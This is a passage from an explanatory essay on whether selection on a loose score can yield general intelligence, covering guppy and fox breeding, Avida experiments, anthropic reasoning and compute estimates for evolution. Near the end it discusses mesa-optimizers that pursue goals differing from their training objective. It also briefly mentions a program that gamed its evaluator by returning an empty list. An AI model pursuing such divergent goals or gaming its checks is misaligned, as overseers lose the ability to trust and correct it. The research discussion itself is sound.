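The maze result is weaker than the final times suggest. Large-brained males were somewhat slower on the first day, which made their improvement look steeper. The difference in learning rate had a *P* value of 0.016 with that day included and 0.064 without it. Fish from the same line are related, so 36 males from six lines provide less evidence than 36 unrelated fish would. The maze tested a different skill from the number test and used a different reward, so it can't show which change brought out an advantage in males.

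The memory result comes from the first trial after each swap. A fish can't yet know that the colours have changed, so the error of choosing the old colour shows that it remembered the earlier lesson. Large-brained females made more of these errors.

Neither group learned the switching rule. Their errors increased over the ten swaps. On the last day of the final swap, small-brained females chose correctly 62.9% of the time and large-brained females 68.3%. Selection on brain size therefore improved abilities that guppies already had but did not produce a more general strategy. Boussard and colleagues conclude that the difference in brain size was too small to produce the large differences in strategy between species.

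### What else changed in the guppies

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that the large-brained fish developed smaller guts and had fewer offspring, although nobody had selected for either change. A likely reason is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, leaving less for digestion and reproduction.

Temperament changed too. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) put 72 fish one at a time into an unfamiliar open tank. Large-brained fish settled down sooner and explored more, and large-brained females spent more time away from the walls. When confined in a separate test, large-brained fish released less of the stress hormone cortisol. But when the team offered 48 fish an unfamiliar food, the large-brained ones were slower to eat it.

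Some of these changes had practical effects. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) released 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, let them settle, and added a predatory fish to each stream. Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer than small-brained ones. Males showed no benefit, perhaps because large-brained males are more colourful and easier for a predator to see. A search that scored only male survival would therefore have shown no advantage to larger brains.

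The difference in brain size may have a simple genetic cause. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, compared gene activity in the front part of the brain and found only one gene, Angiopoietin-1, whose activity clearly differed between the large-brained and small-brained lines. It helps control the growth of blood vessels, and reducing its activity in zebrafish larvae made their brains smaller. Such a gene could also affect other organs, so some of the guppies' other changes may come from the gene rather than from the larger brain.

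### Did the larger brains cause the better learning?

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number test had shown better learning at all. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues restate their objections and answer each one:

| Objection from Healy and Rowe | Reply |
|---|---|
| Small-brained fish may not have eaten during training, so they had no chance to learn | The training food was their only food, and all of them ate every day |
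| Large-brained fish may have preferred four symbols from the start | Untrained fish from the same lines showed no clear preference (*P* = 0.192) |
| A larger brain needs more energy, so those fish may have been hungrier | Large-brained females did not eat more readily in a separate test of 24 fish |
| The symbols changed size between training and testing | This stops fish from using size instead of number, and couldn't create a difference between the lines |
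| Large-brained fish may rely more on sight and small-brained fish more on smell | The proportions of the brain regions were the same in both lines |

The replies to the first and fourth objections are convincing. The reply about hunger is weaker, because a test of 24 fish could easily miss a moderate difference. The test also used an unfamiliar food pellet, so it measured how the fish react to new food as well as how hungry they were. The large-brained females tended to eat the pellet less readily, but they would have to eat it more readily for Healy and Rowe's explanation to hold.

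Temperament is harder to rule out, because a fish that settles down sooner in a strange tank has more time to learn, whatever its capacity. In the maze, the two groups of males took about the same time to leave the starting compartment on the first day, which is evidence against this explanation for that test. The later results on memory and on learning after each swap also make it less likely that a quirk of the number test explains all the results.

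The guppies are therefore better evidence than Tryon's rats that selection can improve learning on several tasks that were not used to select the animals. The advantage was modest, depended on the sex of the fish and the task, and came with drawbacks that scoring only brain size would not have revealed.

### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began selecting farm foxes for breeding solely by how calmly they reacted to people. The foxes became tame, and later accounts also described white patches, floppy ears and curled tails. One proposed explanation is that tameness and these features depend on the same group of embryonic cells, which contribute to pigment, cartilage and the adrenal glands.

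Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this account in a 2020 review. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had bred since the late nineteenth century, and some of the supposed by-products had appeared in farmed foxes before he began. Chance and inbreeding in a small population could have made others more common. The foxes did become tame, but researchers cannot attribute all their other changes to selection for tameness.

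In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether breeding foxes for tameness had also affected their ability to understand human gestures. Young foxes from the tame line used gestures to find hidden food better than young foxes from a control line, and about as well as puppies. The researchers thought that selection against fear and aggression had produced this skill. A fox that isn't afraid of a person can pay attention to where the person is pointing, so the result doesn't require a general increase in intelligence.

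### A complex function in Avida

In Avida, a world of digital organisms, programs can get extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers, which lets them copy themselves faster. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues, the hardest function was EQU, which compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits match, so 0011 and 0101 give 1001. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and had to use it several times to compute EQU.

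EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the team also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when it rewarded only EQU. Selection could preserve the simpler functions while the parts of EQU accumulated. No particular simpler function was essential, and some mutations that contributed to EQU lowered fitness when they first appeared.

EQU was rewarded in both conditions, so it was never an unscored by-product. But if a complex function can't evolve even when it has the largest reward, it is very unlikely to evolve with no reward unless a rewarded function uses most of its parts. Avida programs do share parts this way, as in the earlier example of two linked functions.

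### Memory, representation and learning in simulated agents

In other experiments, researchers scored agents only on a task and then looked for mental abilities that were not part of the score. In 2010 Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded Avida organisms only for progress along a trail. Some places on the trail signalled a left turn and others a right turn, but some signalled only that the organism should repeat its last turn. To respond correctly to that signal, an organism needs a record of what it did before, and organisms that kept such a record evolved.

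Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami measured a richer kind of memory in 2013. Their simulated agents had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The sensors had a gap in the middle, so one reading could fit blocks of different sizes, and an agent had to combine readings over time. The researchers defined representation as the information that an agent's internal state holds about the world beyond what its sensors currently provide:

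$$R = I(E; M \mid S)$$

Here *E* is the state of the environment, *M* is the agent's internal state, *S* is the current sensor reading, and *I* is the information that *E* and *M* share once *S* is known. When a reading fits a small block and a large block equally well, *R* is 1 bit if the internal state always differs between the two cases and 0 if it is unrelated to block size. The team selected agents only for catching and avoiding blocks, but *R* rose as the agents improved.

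In 2020 Anselmo Pontes and colleagues used Avida trails to study the origin of learning. Organisms evolved fixed reflexes to signals that kept the same meaning across generations. Other signals changed meaning between generations but stayed consistent within an organism's life. Under those conditions, some populations evolved associative learning, in which an organism finds out what a signal means and then acts on it. Learning was one of several successful behaviours, and it built on reflexes that had evolved earlier.

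Evolved networks can adapt in ways a designer doesn't expect. In 2003 Kenneth Stanley, Bobby Bryant and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks for a task whose conditions could change during an agent's life. Some networks could change their connection weights as they ran, which is the obvious way to learn. Others had fixed weights and could store information only in their ongoing activity, but evolution solved the task more effectively with these networks. Language models also adapt with fixed weights when they learn in context.

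These experiments show that selection on task success can produce memory, representation and learning. But the researchers designed tasks that agents could not do well without these abilities, which is much easier than finding a task that requires general intelligence. The experiments also provide little evidence of how widely the abilities applied. For example, an organism that remembers its last turn may be unable to remember anything else.

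### When an unscored ability appears

In these cases, abilities that were not scored arose in two ways. Some were necessary for a high score, such as remembering the last turn in Grabowski's organisms. Others shared a cause with the selected trait, as learning ability probably did with brain size in the guppies.

An unselected ability is more likely to persist if fitness depends on it than if it only shares a cause with the selected trait. If a mutation destroys an organism's memory of its last turn, the organism loses the trail and its fitness drops, so selection removes such mutations. But if a mutation enlarged a guppy's brain without improving its learning, selection on brain size would favour it as strongly as one that did both. Researchers can tell the two cases apart in a simulated agent by disabling the ability and checking whether the score falls.

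Both routes can produce something narrow, because the solution that is easiest to reach spreads first. Suppose one mutation helps a rat in one particular maze, for example by making it less afraid of the doors, while general spatial ability requires two mutations together. If each mutation occurs in one birth per thousand, 100,000 births will produce about 100 rats with the specific advantage, but there is only a 10% chance that even one will have the general ability. Once the specific solution has spread, the general one may add little to the score, so selection for it weakens. Tryon used the same maze in every generation, and his score did not penalize solutions that worked only there.

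Changing the task can remove the advantage of a specific solution. In the Avida experiments by Pontes and colleagues, a reflex tied to one meaning of a signal failed when the meaning changed, while an organism that learned could cope with either meaning. A search over neural networks could likewise vary its tasks between generations so that no fixed solution keeps its advantage. But some parts of the task have to stay the same. Learning in Avida evolved from reflexes, which needed signals that stayed reliable for many generations.

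## What natural evolution shows about general intelligence as a by-product

No breeding programme or digital world has produced general intelligence, but natural evolution has. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers used that fact to argue that engineers should be able to do the same. Applied to selection on a loose score, the argument runs as follows:

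1. Natural selection favoured organisms only for leaving more descendants.
2. It produced a species that does mathematics.
3. Selection on a score only loosely related to intelligence can therefore produce general intelligence.
4. Engineers can run a selection process at least as powerful.
5. Engineers can therefore produce general intelligence by selecting on a loose score.

The existence of humans proves only that evolution can produce general intelligence as a by-product. Someone designing an evolutionary search also needs that outcome to be likely, and to be achievable with the available resources and without an entire biosphere.

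### Reproduction stood in for nothing

Unlike a search over networks, natural evolution had no designer and no target, so reproduction was the actual criterion rather than a proxy and could not be gamed. An organism that leaves more descendants by a strange route fully meets that criterion, whereas GenProg's program that returned an empty list satisfied its evaluator without sorting anything. Natural evolution is therefore no evidence that a search with a flawed evaluator will reach intelligence before it finds the flaw.

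Organisms also usually leave many descendants without being intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar single cells, 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and the ability to learn does little for an animal that will probably die young. Intelligence and reproduction go together only under particular conditions, so a search that rewarded only survival would mostly produce the equivalent of bacteria.

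Defenders of the argument can reply that if intelligence arose under such weak and scattered selection, a search that rewards it more directly should do better. That is reasonable if evolution was likely to produce intelligence and didn't do so just by chance.

### Selection built a learner, and culture did much of the rest

Mathematics is only a few thousand years old, which is too recent for genetic change to explain much of it. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the breadth of human ability mainly to culture. People pass some of their knowledge to the next generation, while most of what other animals learn is lost when they die.

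He roughly estimates that if a brain makes two learning updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every generation of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches later generations, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

On this account, evolution produced a brain that could learn and teach, and mathematics came from what people taught one another. The equivalent for neural networks would be a search that finds a good learner, followed by training on a rich body of data to supply the knowledge. But culture can't be the whole explanation. Crows also pass on ways of using tools and have not developed mathematics, so differences between brains must matter too.

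### A world full of competitors

Natural environments were far richer than any benchmark. Organisms lived among predators, prey, parasites and rivals that were also evolving, so a solution that worked for one generation could fail a later one. This put narrow solutions at a disadvantage. Changing the meaning of signals had the same effect in Avida. POET and other open-ended searches are designed to copy this feature by changing the tasks along with the agents.

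Competition doesn't favour intelligence in particular, though. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the competition in natural evolution was between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could leave that out, but nobody knows which parts of the natural environment were needed for general intelligence.

### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Human-level intelligence arose in one lineage among millions. That could mean it is hard to evolve, yet its having arisen at all seems to suggest it isn't too hard. Shulman and Bostrom show why the second inference is unsafe. They compare two possibilities:

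- **Non-hard intelligence:** there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence.
- **Hard intelligence:** workable designs are so rare that only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it.

In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, because the other planets have nobody to ask it. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where certain conditions hold. It is like studying only the winner of a search without knowing how many candidates were tried.

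Researchers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates 1,000, each in a numbered room. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so finding yourself there makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

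| | Self-Sampling only | With Self-Indication added |
|---|---|---|
| Before you learn your room number | Heads and tails equally likely | Tails 100 times as likely |
| After you learn that it is in the first ten | Heads 100 times as likely | Equally likely |
| What human existence alone implies about evolution | Nothing about how hard intelligence is | Non-hard intelligence is favoured by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

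The Self-Indication Assumption preserves the evolutionary argument but has troubling implications. Under it, anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like themselves must conclude that it certainly does. A factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would also outweigh nearly anything biologists could discover. Readers who find these implications unacceptable have to look for evidence in the evolutionary record itself.

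### What octopuses and crows add

Some features of life on Earth, such as echolocation, could have been absent and observers would still have evolved. If echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth raises the odds of 100% over 1% by a factor of 100. The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line, which is an example of convergent evolution, where separate lineages evolve similar abilities.

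The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The human line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without prior training. Since none of these animals is a human ancestor, the observation selection effect can't explain their abilities. The evolution of complex learning from a simple nervous system was therefore probably not a freak event.

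The correction doesn't extend as far as human intelligence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be developed much further, just as a chess program can beat any human without being a step towards general intelligence. All these animals also inherited neurons, which evolved only once. Their shared ancestor may have had other lucky features that are harder to notice. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use proteins and some regulatory genes already present in a common ancestor.

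No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but that is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems. The first species to reach it may become the dominant tool-user and drive its closest rivals extinct, so its members would usually find themselves alone even if the last stage of evolving this intelligence were easy.

### How many lucky steps there could have been

The timing of evolution provides a second kind of evidence. Life on Earth took about 80% of the planet's habitable period to produce humans. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson modelled evolution as a sequence that includes some hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. Among the few planets that complete *n* such steps in time, the share that finish as early as Earth did is roughly

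$$\left(\frac{t_e}{t_0}\right)^n \approx 0.8^n$$

where *t<sub>e</sub>* is the time evolution took and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the habitable period. With seven hard steps the share is 21%, with 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is about two in ten billion. A long run of improbable steps would almost always have finished much closer to the deadline.

The model also makes it unlikely that two hard steps occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If the last of seven hard steps happened in that period, the chance that any of the other six also did is below 1%.

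The timing limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick within an hour. If we hear only about successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years will both appear to have opened in a fraction of an hour. One extremely improbable change between apes and humans would therefore fit the record. Shulman and Bostrom accept that extreme difficulty is still consistent with the evidence, but the convergent cases and the timing rule out many specific versions of that hypothesis.

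For an engineer, it matters which step in the evolution of intelligence was hard. A lucky origin of life would be irrelevant because computers don't need cells, but luck in brain design during the last few million years would matter a great deal. The animal cases can't provide evidence about that period.

### The evolution anchor

Even if evolution was likely to produce intelligence, copying evolution may take too much computation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation all animal brains have performed since the first neurons, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This "evolution anchor" is one of the report's six ways to estimate the computation needed to train a model that could transform the economy, using 2020 architectures and algorithms.

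| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10¹⁶ seconds | About 600 million years, rounded |
| Animals alive at any moment | 10²¹ | Estimates for nematodes, which are tiny worms |
| Computation per animal | 10⁴ FLOP per second | A nematode with about 7,500 synapses |
| All animals together | 10²⁵ FLOP per second | 10²¹ × 10⁴ |
| Total | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ |

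Nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would contribute about as much as nematodes today, but for most of evolutionary history there were few humans or none.

The inputs are very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that 10²⁵ neurons were alive at a time over a billion years. At 1,000 FLOP per second per neuron, the requirement of a simple neuron model, the total is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, thousands of times Cotra's. More detailed models would raise the total by up to seven orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses a thermodynamic argument to suggest an upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, about a fifth of Cotra's figure.

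The largest training runs of 2026 are far below all of these numbers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for training GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI lists 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run in its published summary. Many strong models used less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, discusses a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply to the post notes that the largest ones could still have used more.

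By Cotra's estimate, evolution's total compute is therefore about 100 trillion times that used to train GPT-6 Astra, which matches about 100 seconds of evolution. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, if developers could get enough chips, money and electricity.

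### Why engineers might need far less

Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight as the right estimate, and thought it about 90% likely that this much computation or less would be enough. One reason is that natural selection is a very slow way to learn. Each lifetime provides a noisy result, while gradient training calculates a useful direction for every weight at every step. AlphaStar, a game-playing network from 2019, used less computation than one second of evolution, when the most capable animals would have been something like tiny jellyfish.

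Engineers can also choose the conditions for evolution. The size of a natural population depends on how much food and space there is, not on how many individuals an efficient search would need. Many deaths are due to luck, so survival is a noisy measure of ability. Shulman and Bostrom suggest replacing it with a series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests in simple, abstract environments. They guess that all such improvements together could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range that reflects how little anyone knows. Closing the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Cotra's total would take a reduction of 14 orders of magnitude.

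Language models further reduce the computation needed, in a way that neither estimate included. Natural mutation keeps producing changes that have reliably killed their carriers before, and it makes no use of the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. A language model that proposes edits to a network can use both past failures and the effects of similar edits. It can also start from existing architectures instead of a random net of a few dozen cells. Language models help most where human designs are already good, and they have less relevant information when a search needs a kind of design that nobody has described.

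The abilities of current language models are strong evidence that many kinds of reasoning don't require 10⁴¹ FLOP. But these models need less compute partly because they learn from text written by people, whose brains evolved and whose knowledge took thousands of years to accumulate. A search without this text would be a fairer comparison with evolution, and nobody has run one at a similar scale.

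Pope argues that the best known way to gain capability from a fixed amount of computation is to train one large model, after using small models to tune the process. He thinks splitting the same computation among millions of small networks with slightly different designs would repeat evolution's inefficiency. This is a good argument against a vast outer search over architectures, but it doesn't rule out a modest search that finds a better design for the large model.

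### Why they might need far more

Cotra's total counts only the computation done by brains. Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which those brains evolved. A simulation has to calculate the physics that nature provided.

Simulating a creature's body and surroundings can easily take more computation than simulating its brain. Suppose a simulation represents a worm's body and surroundings with 1,000 points, spends ten operations on each, and updates them 1,000 times a second. It needs 10⁷ FLOP per second, 1,000 times as much as Cotra allows for the worm's nervous system. The total rises from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁴ FLOP, even for this very crude world. Simulating every atom would be infeasible. Giving the creatures robot bodies would avoid the simulation, but Shulman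 and Bostrom estimate that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years to repeat.

They doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence, and simple games or symbolic problems would take far less computation. But a simple environment contains fewer situations where a general ability is useful, so the designer has to know which features to keep. A designer who could pick them reliably would already understand much of what produces general intelligence.

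The observation selection effect could raise the compute requirement further. If only one Earth-like planet in a million evolves intelligence, a faithful simulation would need a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP, not counting the environments. Cotra's anchor assumes that a history like Earth's is typical.

### What evolution implies about the aims of the systems it produces

Some researchers cite human evolution as a warning that a capable system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes a base optimizer, the process that selects or trains a system, from a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. The two optimizers' objectives can favor the same behavior during training but different behavior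 later. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things, and would then head for the wrong object when the doors are blue.

In Hubinger and colleagues' analogy, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, but most people don't care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call the analogy evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

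Pope argues that evolution provides no useful evidence about AI. Each person's brain learns throughout life from rewards and surprises, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs on different data. The usual reading instead treats them as one system that evolution trained in one environment and modern life tested in another. Evolution also never corrected a brain that was learning the wrong thing during a person's lifetime, whereas developers can watch a training run and change it.

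*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects to the warning on different grounds, arguing that human intelligence succeeded by evolution's own measure because it greatly increased the number of humans. If intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we should expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations, but we find none. The missing ruins are weak evidence, because there may have been no earlier civilizations to fail. The growth of the human population is also subject to an observation selection effect, because a species that had died out could not examine its own history.

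Pope's reply works better for ordinary training than for evolutionary architecture search. The search is more like natural evolution because what each candidate learns is usually lost. Even so, the designer normally writes the loss function that every candidate learns from, and Pope expects a choice such as the Lion optimizer over Adam to have very little effect on a model's values. The analogy with the brain becomes closer if the search also evolves the loss or the reward. Natural selection shaped the brain's reward system, which responds to things like food and company but does not measure how many descendants a person will leave.
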